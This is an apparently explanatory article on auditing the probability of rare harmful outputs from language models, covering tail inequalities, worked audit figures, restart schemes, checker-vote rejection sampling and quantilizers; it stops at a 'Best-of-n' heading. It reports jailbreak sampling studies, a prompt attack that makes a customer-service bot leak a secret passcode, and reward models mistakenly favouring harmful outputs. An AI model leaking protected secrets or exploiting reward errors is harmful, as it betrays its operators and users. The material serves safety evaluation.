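# Bounding and auditing the probability of rare harmful outputs from sampled generation

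## Average harm, rare harm and the inequalities that connect them

A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produces text, images or other material by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from data. Because every output is a random draw, a model can answer the same request acceptably thousands of times and then once give a wrong drug dose or instructions for something dangerous. Developers and auditors mostly measure average behaviour, because a few hundred draws are enough for a rough estimate of an average. Rare harmful outputs still cause damage, though, and a service that answers millions of requests a day makes enough draws for rare events to occur regularly.

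The inequalities of Markov, Cantelli and Hoeffding, which all have short proofs, use an average to bound the probability of a rare, large value. How tight the bound is depends on whether the auditor knows only the mean, the mean and the variance, or the individual outputs.

### Sampling an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

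P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*. At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. A lower temperature moves probability towards the most likely tokens, and in the limit T = 0 the program always takes the most likely one, which is called *greedy* decoding. The program draws one token, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With only two plausible choices at each step, a prompt has about 10^60 possible 200-token replies, and nearly all of them will never be seen.

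Greedy decoding shows only one of the outputs a model can give to a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this leaves out. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and gave each one to five small open models with safety training, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful greedy answer to 0.3% of the requests, but gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples to 17.9% of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 1.6% with greedy decoding, but 74.0% and 63.9% respectively with repeated sampling. Every request invited harm, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic.

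### Harm scores, query risk and exposure

Calculating average harm requires a *harm score* for each output, which is a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst). The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is harmful, often by assigning a harm score. Angell and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model as the judge, which gave each output a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted an output as harmful if it scored at least 0.75, which on this scale is the same as scoring above 0.5.

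The *tail probability* is the probability that one sampled output has a harm score above a stated threshold. The *query risk* is the probability that one output sampled for a fixed prompt is harmful; some papers call it the "elicitation probability". In real traffic the prompt also varies, so the service's overall risk per output is the query risk averaged over the prompts users send.

The *exposure*, N, is the number of outputs that the system will produce over the period the safety claim covers. Suppose each output is harmful with probability p, and suppose *independence*: the result of one draw changes nothing about the probabilities of another. Then all N outputs are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, and

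P(at least one harmful output) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 10^-6 and N = one million, the chance of at least one harmful output is 0.632, while the expected number of harmful outputs, Np, is exactly 1. In a footnote with these same values, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance by Np and get 1, but this approximation is good only when Np is far below 1. About 37% of periods with one million outputs contain no harmful output, and the periods with two or more bring the average up to 1.

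If each output has a probability p = 10^-6 of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output is 9.5% over 100,000 outputs and 95% over three million. To keep that chance to 1% over a million outputs, p has to be about 10^-8. These calculations multiply the probabilities for individual outputs, which is invalid when outputs depend on one another, as turns in the same conversation do.

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and reads 10,000 harmless answers to each prompt, it will report at least one harmful answer for 63% of the prompts. Measuring the percentage of prompts that produce at least one harmful output in 10,000 therefore requires a judge with a false-alarm rate well below what a test on a few hundred labelled examples could establish. Angell and colleagues list the fallibility of model judges as a limitation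 of their work, though they worry more about harmful behaviour that a judge would miss.

### Markov's inequality: what the mean alone implies

Let X be the harm score of one sampled output and μ its mean. Markov's inequality holds for any random quantity that is never negative, and for any a > 0:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ / a.

The proof replaces each score X with a simpler score Y, which equals a when X is at least a and 0 otherwise. Y is never larger than X, so the mean of Y is at most μ. Y takes only the values 0 and a, so its mean is a × P(X ≥ a). Dividing by a gives the inequality. Outputs that score above a also score at least a, so the bound holds for the tail probability too.

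By Markov's inequality, a model with mean harm score 0.001 can score 0.5 or more on at most 0.2% of its outputs. The mean alone does not determine how close the model comes to this limit. A model that scores 0.001 on every output never reaches 0.5. A model that scores 0 on 99.8% of its outputs and 0.5 on the other 0.2% has the same mean, but it reaches 0.5 as often as the inequality allows.

The same construction, with probability μ/a on the score a and the rest on 0, works for any mean μ and threshold a with μ ≤ a. No valid bound that uses only the mean can therefore be lower than μ/a. (For scores strictly above a, moving the upper value slightly above a brings the tail probability as close to μ/a as one likes.) Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, add that equality occurs only for two-valued distributions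 of this sort. For every other distribution, the true tail probability is below the bound, sometimes far below it.

Bounding rare harm through the mean becomes impractical when a model generates many outputs. Keeping the chance of at least one bad output in a million samples to 1% requires a tail probability of about 10^-8. For Markov's inequality to guarantee this at a threshold of 0.5, the mean harm score would have to be below 5 × 10^-9, and no practical number of scored outputs can establish an average that small.

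Some training methods nevertheless control only the mean. Safe RLHF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the expected harmfulness score, called the cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that this limit is often inadequate where the tail matters, and proposes instead that the trained model's cost should be stochastically smaller than a reference model's. This means that the trained model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost threshold. The requirement covers the whole tail, but if the reference model often produces harmful outputs, the trained model may too.

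*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measures the gap between average and rare harm in simulated agents. It examines reinforcement-learning policies, which are rules for acting learned by trial and error, under a budget for the expected cost of one episode. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. By the same reasoning as Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative and the mean stays within the budget, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the budget, because a tenth of the episodes at that level is enough to bring the overall mean up to the budget. A policy with a figure above ten must therefore have exceeded its budget on average too, while lower figures are compatible with a mean within the budget.

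A mean can also give a lower bound on the tail probability. Since no score exceeds 1, the mean μ is at most a + (1 − a) × P(X > a), so P(X > a) is at least (μ − a)/(1 − a). For a safe-looking model, μ is below a, so the bound is negative and uninformative. The bound is useful for systems that are often wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, applies the same algebra to language models that may decline to answer. If a model's mean error is 0.24 and the target for the answers it does give is 0.10, it must decline at least 15.6% of the inputs, however well it chooses them.

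### Cantelli's inequality: what the variance adds

Two models with the same mean differ in how far their scores spread, and the variance σ² measures the spread. Write t = a − μ for the distance from the mean up to the threshold, with t > 0. Cantelli's inequality states that

P(X ≥ a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

The proof is Markov's inequality again, applied to a square. For any u ≥ 0, the event X − μ ≥ t implies (X − μ + u)² ≥ (t + u)². The mean of the left-hand square is σ² + u², so the probability is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². This holds for every u, and the choice u = σ²/t makes it smallest and gives the formula. Ramdas and Manole trace the result to Chebyshev in 1874, half a century before Cantelli, and remark that Chebyshev is commonly thought to have proved Markov's inequality as well. (Markov was his doctoral student.)

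If the mean is again 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.01, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a score of 0.5 or more to about 0.04%, a fifth of Markov's 0.2%. Cantelli's bound is lower than Markov's exactly when σ² < μ(a − μ). The right-hand side is the variance of the two-valued distribution that made Markov's inequality exact.

Marshall and Olkin (1960), in *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type*, describe the one-sided bound as sharp, so the mean and variance alone cannot give a better bound in general. In the example, a model that scores 0.5 on 0.04% of its outputs and about 0.0008 on all the others has the required mean and variance and attains the bound.

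In practice the variance is hard to estimate because it depends on the rare outputs that the auditor is trying to bound. If outputs that score 1 occur with probability 10^-4, they add about 10^-4 to the variance, as much as the whole variance in the example. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the sample variance is too small by about 10^-4.

### Hoeffding's inequality: what a sample implies about the mean

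So far the mean was simply there. An auditor has to estimate it from n sampled outputs, and their average, m, will differ from μ by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits that luck. For independent scores between 0 and 1 and any ε > 0,

P(m ≤ μ − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Weisstein's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which each variable may have its own range. The proof also starts from Markov's inequality, this time applied to an exponential. Let S be the total shortfall, n(μ − m). For any λ > 0, the event S ≥ nε is the same as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε), so its probability is at most the mean of exp(λS) divided by exp(λnε). Because the outputs are independent, the mean of exp(λS) is a product of n factors, one for each output. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when scores span a range of 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε), which is smallest at λ =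 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to a chosen error rate δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the lower-bound version of this formula to a policy's mean performance, whereas the auditor wants an upper bound on harm.

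Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average score of many outputs is likely to be from its true value, but it doesn't limit the score of any single output. Suppose a model's outputs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 1, the worst possible harm score, and otherwise score 0. Over a million independent outputs, the average score will, with 95% probability, be less than 0.0013 above its true value of 0.0001. Yet about 100 of those outputs will score 1, and the chance that none does is about e^-100. As the number of outputs grows, the average tends to get closer to its true value, while the chance that at least one output scores 1 rises.

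### Bounds on the system and bounds on the estimate

Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities let us derive one fact about the model's distribution from another. They involve no sampling, so their bounds have no confidence level. If the true mean score is 0.001, then by Markov's inequality at most 0.2% of outputs score 0.5 or more.

An auditor uses Hoeffding's inequality to draw a conclusion about a distribution from a sample. The inequality gives an *upper confidence limit*, a value computed from test data by a procedure whose result falls below the true quantity at most a stated share of the time. For a 95% limit, if many auditors follow the procedure on fresh samples, at least 95% of them will get a limit at or above the true quantity. The 95% is not the share of outputs that are safe.

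Safe RLHF tries to keep a model's expected cost under a limit but does not guarantee that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that guarantee, at a chosen confidence level. The guarantee is a bound on an estimate, and it covers only expected cost, so a claim about rare outputs needs a further bound on the system. If that bound is Markov's inequality, the costs must be non-negative.

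### A worked example

An auditor draws 10,000 independent outputs from a model. Their average harm score is 0.001, and none scores above 0.5. What can the auditor claim, at 95% confidence, about the probability that the next output scores above 0.5?

One way to bound the tail probability is to bound the mean first. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.0122, so the mean is below about 0.0132. By Markov's inequality, dividing this by the threshold of 0.5 bounds the tail probability at about 2.6%. The confidence stays at 95% because Markov's inequality adds no further chance of error.

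The other method counts the outputs that score above 0.5 and ignores their exact scores. If the tail probability were q, the chance that none of 10,000 outputs scores above 0.5 would be (1 − q)^10,000. This falls to 5% at q ≈ 0.0003, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the tail probability is below about 0.03%, nearly 90 times lower than the bound from the mean.

Both steps of the longer route contribute to the difference. Even if the auditor knew that the mean was exactly 0.001, Markov's inequality would still give a bound of 0.2%, because the bound must hold even for a model whose harm comes entirely from outputs scoring just above 0.5. The auditor's 10,000 outputs are evidence against such a model, but averaging their scores discards that evidence.

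The rest comes from Hoeffding's margin. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the margin amounts to assuming a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 and the variance of a model that scores 0 on half its outputs and 1 on the other half. Scores that average 0.001 and never pass 0.5 have a sample variance of at most 0.0005. *Empirical Bernstein* limits make use of this by replacing the assumed variance with the sample variance. In the version that Kotte uses, the limit on the mean is

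m + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the sample variance. For the example it comes to about 0.0025, and Markov's inequality then gives about 0.5%.

| What the auditor uses | 95% upper limit on the probability of a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Average score, with Hoeffding and then Markov | 2.6% |
| Share of outputs above 0.5 (zero), with Hoeffding | 1.2% |
| Average score and sample variance, with empirical Bernstein and then Markov | 0.5% |
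| Number of outputs above 0.5 (none in 10,000) | 0.03% |

The second row applies Hoeffding's inequality to a yes-or-no score, 1 for an output above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It uses the same evidence as the last row, but its bound is 40 times higher because Hoeffding's margin shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, while the limit from a clean count shrinks as one over the sample size. Even if every score were 0, an auditor who combined Hoeffding's and Markov's inequalities would need about 67 million outputs to match the limit that a clean count gives with 10,000.

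Kotte's tests show how much the choice of limit matters outside such extreme cases. They covered 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and error target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's limit was enough to certify 51 combinations, the empirical Bernstein limit 72, and a newer test based on betting 80. At relaxed targets, Hoeffding's limit sometimes did better than Bernstein's. The models had mean errors between 3% and 80%, where the variance is large. Hoeffding's inequality is weakest when the variance is small, as it is for rare harm.

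Ramdas and Manole have another way to narrow the margin. They multiply the threshold in Markov's inequality by a random number between 0 and 1 and show that the bound still holds. Hoeffding's proof uses Markov's inequality, so the same change makes his intervals about 14% narrower on average at 95% confidence. One drawback, which they discuss, matters for an audit because somebody who dislikes the result can draw the random number again and report the better one. The method also doesn't help with the tail probability of a given model, because what counts as harm fixes the threshold.

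Auditors can count harmful outputs only if they have a verdict on every output, which is not always the case. A developer may publish only the average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* notes that evaluations on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, commonly report an aggregate cost, and readers cannot recover the tail from it. Harm may also be measurable only in total, as when a bank knows what an automated assistant's errors cost it in a month but cannot assign the losses to individual replies. Sometimes the mean comes from a mathematical proof about the system rather than from a sample. In each of these cases, auditors are left with Markov's inequality, or Cantelli's if they also have a reliable figure for the variance.

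Where counting is possible, the limit it gives depends on the judge. If the judge recognises only half of the outputs that should score above 0.5, the limit doubles to 0.06%. Even a limit of 0.03% allows for 300 outputs above the threshold in every million, so 10,000 clean outputs are far too few to support a claim that a large service will produce none.

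## Randomised quicksort and the value of starting again

Nobody knows the true probability that a language model will produce a given kind of harm, so it is hard to tell how close a bound is to it. Randomised quicksort, which sorts a list by making random choices, is easier to study because every choice has a known probability and a short formula gives the exact chance of the worst case. The algorithm's running time is usually close to the average and very occasionally far above it.

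### Sorting with random pivots

Quicksort picks one item of the list, the *pivot*, and compares every other item with it. This splits the list into the items below the pivot and the items above it. The algorithm then does the same to each sublist until none has more than one item. The randomised version picks each pivot uniformly at random. The usual measure of running time is the number of comparisons.

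Fill and Hung (2019) recall in *QuickSort* that the expected number of comparisons for n distinct items is 2(n + 1)H_n − 4n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 1,000 items, H_n is about 7.485 and the expected number is about 10,986. The worst case occurs when every pivot is the smallest or largest item of its sublist, because each round then removes only the pivot. Sorting 1,000 items then takes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons.

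Randomised quicksort makes 10,986 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 distinct items, and 499,500 in the worst case. By Markov's inequality, the chance of the worst case is at most 10,986 / 499,500, or 2.2%. The true chance is much smaller. The worst case requires every pivot to be the smallest or largest item in its sublist, which has probability 2/m for a sublist of m items. Multiplying these probabilities from m = n down to m = 2 gives 2^(n−1)/n!, which for 1,000 items is about 1.3 × 10^-2267.

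Markov's bound is this loose because it uses only the mean, and adding the variance closes little of the gap. *The Quicksort algorithm and related topics* (Iliopoulos, 2013) gives a full proof of the exact formula for the variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 640 comparisons for 1,000 items. With that figure, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of the worst case to 1.7 in a million, which is still more than 2,200 orders of magnitude too high.

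### Why quicksort's tail is so small

McDiarmid and Hayward showed in 1996 how fast the tail shrinks as lists grow. In the form that Iliopoulos gives, the number of comparisons differs from its mean by more than a share ε of that mean with probability

n^( −2ε( ln ln n − ln(1/ε) + O(ln ln ln n) ) ),

for any ε above 1/ln n and up to 1. At ε = 1, which covers runs that take more than twice the expected time, this falls faster than any fixed power of n. Chebyshev's inequality gives only a bound of order 1/(ε ln n)². The theorem yields no figure for 1,000 items, however. Without the O(·) term it would give about 10^-11.6, but the term hides an unspecified multiple of ln ln ln n, which at this size is a third of ln ln n.

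The proof relies mainly on the *method of bounded differences*, which bounds how far a quantity strays from its mean when it depends on many random choices, each with a limited effect. For 1,000 items, the first pivot can shift the expected total by up to about 1,370 comparisons, the difference between picking the smallest item and picking the middle one. A pivot in a sublist of m items can shift it by at most about 1.4m comparisons.

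With those limits alone, if successive pivots could split sublists of 1,000, 999, 998 items and so on, the method would bound the chance of exceeding twice the mean at roughly 70%, which is worse than Markov's 50%. McDiarmid and Hayward therefore also proved that sublists shrink quickly. After k rounds of splitting, the chance that any sublist still holds at least a share α of the items is at most α(2e ln(1/α)/k)^k, provided k ≥ ln(1/α). With 1,000 items, the chance that a sublist of 100 or more remains after 20 rounds is below 9 in a million. The method's bound depends on the sum of the squared sublist lengths. The sublists in one round contain at most n items in total, so this sum is small once the longest sublist is short.

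Sauerwald (2023), in *Concentration Inequalities, Application to Quick-Sort, Extensions*, gets a cruder result from a much shorter proof. A pivot is good if neither sublist it creates has more than two thirds of the items, which happens about a third of the time. An item is alone in its sublist after fewer than 3 ln n good pivots. If it is still being sorted after 24 ln n rounds, more than 21 ln n of its pivots must have been bad, when the expected number is at most 16 ln n. The probability of this is at most 1/n² for a single item, and so at most 1/n for at least one of the n items. For 1,000 items, quicksort therefore needs no more than about 166,000 comparisons with probability at least 99.9%.

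Both proofs need a limit on how much worse one random choice can make the result. Generated text has no such limit, because a single early token can turn a refusal into compliance and move the harm score from 0 to 1. If each of 200 independent draws can change the score by 1, the method of bounded differences gives a useless bound of 99% on the chance that the score exceeds its mean by at least 1.

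### Restarting a slow run

A randomised algorithm can be modified to make very long runs unlikely, even if only its expected running time is known. Alt, Guibas and colleagues (1992), in *A Method for Obtaining Randomized Algorithms with Small Tail Probabilities*, consider algorithms whose answer is always correct and whose running time is random. Their modified algorithm runs the original for up to twice its expected time and, if it has not finished by then, restarts it with new random choices.

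By Markov's inequality, each run overruns with probability at most 1/2. The runs are independent, so k runs in a row all overrun with probability at most 2^-k.

For 1,000 items, the limit on each run is 21,972 comparisons, so 22 runs fit within the worst case of 499,500. The chance that all 22 overrun is at most 2^-22, or about one in four million, whereas applying Markov's inequality once to 499,500 comparisons gave a bound of 2.2%. If the variance is also known, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of one overrun to 0.34% and the chance of 22 in a row to less than 10^-54.

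Twice the mean is a convenient limit but not the best one. Alt and colleagues prove that if only the mean is known, no restart schedule can guarantee a chance below e^-t of taking at least t times the mean. A schedule that draws each limit at random from an exponential distribution comes close, guaranteeing a chance of at most e^-(t−1). For a total time of 20 times the mean, the fixed limit guarantees a failure chance of at most 0.1%, and the random limits guarantee at most 5.6 × 10^-9. No schedule can guarantee less than 2.1 × 10^-9. This lower bound comes from algorithms whose running time has an exponential distribution. The expected remaining time of such a run is the same however long it has lasted, so stopping it gains nothing.

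Restarting can help even when an algorithm's mean running time is infinite. In *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) consider an algorithm that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Stopping each run after one second and restarting gives an expected total of 100 seconds. They also show that, without knowing anything about the running times, one can draw each run's limit of t seconds with probability proportional to 1/t² and have an expected total time within a logarithmic factor of the best schedule's.

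The argument depends on fresh randomness in every run. A version of quicksort that always takes the first item as the pivot still averages 10,986 comparisons over randomly shuffled lists, but on a list that is already sorted it makes 499,500 every time, and restarting only repeats the same run. The 50% limit on the probability of an overrun has to hold for the particular list being sorted, over the algorithm's own random choices. Likewise, an average risk of 1% across a service's traffic may mean a query risk of 1% on every prompt, in which case drawing a new output helps, or a query risk of 100% on one prompt in a hundred, in which case it does not.

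Restarting also works only if the system can detect the failure. A sorting program can count comparisons to detect when a run has exceeded its limit. A language model finishes a harmful reply just as it finishes a harmless one, so a judge has to recognise the harm before the system can discard the reply and draw another.

### Redrawing text until enough checkers approve

If the judge never erred, redrawing text would work as well as restarting quicksort. With a query risk of p, the chance that m independent drafts are all harmful is p^m, and the system could release the first harmless one. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) studies judges that can err. In its procedure, Repeated Checking with Regeneration, a language model writes a draft and n identical checkers, also language models, vote on it separately.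 The checkers sample at a non-zero temperature, so their votes can differ. If at least k approve, the system releases the draft. Otherwise the generator writes new drafts until one passes.

They tested the procedure on two tasks, each using one prompt chosen because it often made the model fail. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a quadratic problem, and then a user insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave an incorrect answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer-service bot running on the older GPT-3.5-turbo was instructed to keep a passcode secret, and an attack prompt made it leak the code in 11 of 50 trials.

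Suppose a share b of drafts are bad, and a bad draft passes the vote with probability q_b and a good one with probability q_g. The share of released outputs that are bad is then

b q_b / ( b q_b + (1 − b) q_g ).

With six checkers, Watts and Sokol collected 1,000 approved outputs on each task. On the mathematics problem, 15.6% of these were wrong (95% interval 13.4% to 17.8%), and the process used 6.6 times the resources of a single unchecked answer. On the passcode task, 3.2% leaked the code (2.3% to 4.5%). Comparing this with the original 22% overstates the improvement, because only 168 of the 1,137 drafts in this run (14.8%) leaked the code.

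The paper states that a draft needed four approvals, but its figures fit a threshold of three. With the measured approval rates, the formula gives failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% at three approvals, which exactly match the published predictions, and 3.7% and 0.35% at four. In mathematics, 42% of drafts passed, which is much closer to the 43% expected with three approvals than the 31% expected with four. The test runs therefore probably released drafts with three approvals out of six.

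### Does failure fall exponentially with cost?

Watts and Sokol claim that the failure rate falls exponentially as computation increases. Hoeffding's inequality shows why this is plausible. On the mathematics problem, a checker approved a wrong answer 21% of the time and a correct one 73% of the time. If the system requires approval from half of n checkers and their votes on a draft are independent, a wrong answer that each checker approves with probability 0.21 passes with probability at most exp(−2n × 0.29²). Adding fourteen checkers cuts this bound about tenfold, while computation grows only in proportion to n. Correct answers also pass more reliably as n grows.

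This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally convincing. Under the same assumption, Watts and Sokol estimated that each tenfold reduction in failures on the mathematics problem would take an extra 3.84 times the computation of an unchecked answer. When they gave every sampled draft its own approval rate, the figure rose to 9.91, and to 13.4 for the passcode task. On these more cautious estimates, a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 109 times as much computation as unchecked output for the mathematics problem and 160 times as much for the passcode task. They extrapolated these figures from 100 and 50 drafts respectively, and the lowest failure rate they measured was 3.2%.

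Their proof of the exponential law assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when there are so many possible outputs. Even when the assumption holds, the method may require too much computation to be practical. The threshold has to be higher than the approval rate of every unsafe output, and if only one draft in 1,000 has an approval rate above that threshold, each released output takes about 1,000 drafts, with a full set of votes on each.

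### Errors that all the checkers share

Extra votes remove mistakes that a checker makes by chance. But if the checkers' common training has taught them to accept a falsehood in a harmful draft, they will all approve the draft, however many checkers there are.

Suppose 10% of drafts are harmful, each checker approves 95% of harmless drafts, and a majority decides. In the first case, each checker independently approves any harmful draft with probability 20%. In the second, every checker approves the same 2% of harmful drafts, and each checker independently approves any other harmful draft with probability 20%.

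| Checkers | Harmful share of released outputs, no shared errors | Harmful share, when 2% of harmful drafts convince every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.64% | 0.85% |
| 11 | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| 21 | 0.011% | 0.23% |
| 41 | 0.00009% | 0.22% |

Going from 21 checkers to 41 cuts the failure rate more than a hundredfold if the checkers share no errors, but barely changes it if they do, because 0.2% of all drafts are harmful ones that every checker passes. These drafts keep the failure rate from falling below 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.9), or 0.22%. Only a different kind of check, or a generator that produces fewer such drafts, can lower that limit.

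There is some evidence of such drafts in the passcode test. If all leaks had been equally convincing, about 8% would have received three approvals out of six, but 32 of the 168 leaking drafts (19%) passed. Some leaks were clearly much more persuasive than average, though this does not prove that any would convince every checker.

Redrawing creates another problem on prompts where nearly every draft is harmful. With 11 checkers and no shared errors, a harmful draft passes only 1.2% of the time. But if 99% of the drafts for some prompt are harmful and the system redraws until one passes, 54% of what it releases is harmful. A service can avoid this by refusing to answer after a few rejected drafts. If it stops after one, it releases a harmful output in about 1.2% of attempts, but it answers hardly anyone who sends that prompt.

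To find the floor, an auditor has to look for harmful drafts that most checkers approve, and a small sample may not contain any. If 2% of harmful drafts pass every checker, a sample with 62 harmful drafts, as in the mathematics task, has a 29% chance of including none that do. With 11 harmful drafts, as in the passcode task, the chance is 80%.

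## Quantilizers, best-of-n and training with a divergence penalty

Developers often select a model's outputs for quality as well as safety. A *reward model*, usually a language model trained on people's preferences, gives each output a score called its reward. The system can then release the output with the highest reward, or developers can train the language model until its outputs score well. Both methods make high-scoring outputs more common, including any rare harmful output that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

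To measure how much more common harmful outputs become after selection or training, an auditor needs a *reference distribution*, which is a distribution over outputs whose risk the auditor knows or trusts. Here it's usually the model's output distribution before selection or training.

### What a limit on the density ratio guarantees

The *density ratio* of an output is how many times more likely the new generator makes it than the reference does. Write P for the new generator's probabilities and Q for the reference's, and suppose that P(y) ≤ R × Q(y) for every output y. For any set E of outputs, adding up the probabilities gives

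P(E) = Σ P(y) ≤ R × Σ Q(y) = R × Q(E),

where both sums run over the outputs in E. If c(y) ≥ 0 is the cost of output y, multiplying each term by c(y) and summing over all outputs shows that the expected cost is also at most R times the reference's. No smaller factor than the largest density ratio works for every event, because E could be the single output with that ratio.

If the reference produces some kind of harm with probability 10^-9 and R is 100, the new generator produces it with probability at most 10^-7.

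The bound on expected cost can fail if some costs are negative. Suppose half of the reference's outputs have cost 1 and the other half have cost −1, so the expected cost is 0. With R = 2, a generator may produce only the outputs with cost 1. Its expected cost is then 1, which is greater than any multiple of 0.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which selects for high utility while keeping the density ratio within a chosen limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other action gets probability 0. By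 the lemma, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Suppose a disastrous action comes up once in a million draws from the reference, and the utility function mistakenly ranks that action first. A program that maximises utility takes it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it once in 10,000 draws.

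Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility among generators whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's for every non-negative cost function. For a cost function that is positive only at a single action y, this condition becomes P(y) ≤ Q(y)/q. Under these caps, expected utility is highest when the best action gets all the probability its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is how the quantilizer assigns them. The result suits a designer who knows only that costs are never negative, since one who knew which actions were harmful could exclude them.

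*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. If 5 of 100 such states are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, the average true reward is still at least 0.95δ. An agent that maximizes observed reward may instead pick a corrupt state.

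### Quantilizing one action at a time

The 1/q bound applies to one draw. If a system takes T successive actions and quantilizes each separately, the density ratio of the whole sequence is the product of T ratios, which can reach (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1 and ten actions, this maximum is ten billion.

For example, a customer-service bot might have ten equally likely wordings for each of six messages and cause harm only if the six choices together encode a particular six-digit passcode. The reference leaks the passcode with probability 10^-6. Quantilizing each message separately at q = 0.1 leaves one wording per message, so if the utility function ranks the wordings that encode the passcode highest, the bot leaks it every time. Quantilizing all six messages as a single action at the same q keeps the probability at or below 10^-5.

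If the total cost is the sum of the actions' individual costs, quantilizing each action separately still multiplies the total by at most 1/q. The larger factor matters when harm depends on a combination of actions. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In the second case, large benefits may offset large costs in the reference distribution, and selection may not preserve that balance, as in the example with negative costs.

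### Whether the reference is safe enough

The main objection to quantilizers is that their bound is only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But the paper raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q increases the risk while seeming to improve performance, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

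The objection is serious because so much testing is needed. To guarantee a tail probability of 10^-8 after quantilizing at q = 0.01, the reference's own tail probability must be at most 10^-10. Showing this at 95% confidence by counting takes about 30 billion samples from the reference, none of them harmful.

One reply is that designers know more about the failures that matter most. In *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), the reference is a teacher's demonstrations. Carey argues that teachers may forget to penalise some possible failures but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument covers common failures but doesn't establish how rare the others are. Another reply is that a relative bound may be enough. A hospital that accepts the risk of its current system can decide whether up to ten times that risk is tolerable, but it needs some idea of the current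 risk to do so.

If the reference is a model trained to imitate trusted people, the bound applies to the imitation, not the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every explanation of people's past behaviour that still fits the data. In an unprecedented situation, this imitator may assign simple, reward-maximising behaviour enough probability that a system kept close to it would adopt that behaviour. More training data lets the system safely diverge further from the imitator, but the safe limit grows extremely slowly.

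LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a contributor to the discussion of Forethought's article on risk-averse AIs calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Without such training, a program can draw m outputs from the reference, keep the k with the highest reward and release one of those at random. Each of the m outputs has at most a 1/k chance of release, so if the reference is harmful with probability p, the released output is harmful with probability at most mp/k. With m = 1,000 and k = 10, the bound is 100p, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

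### Best-of-n

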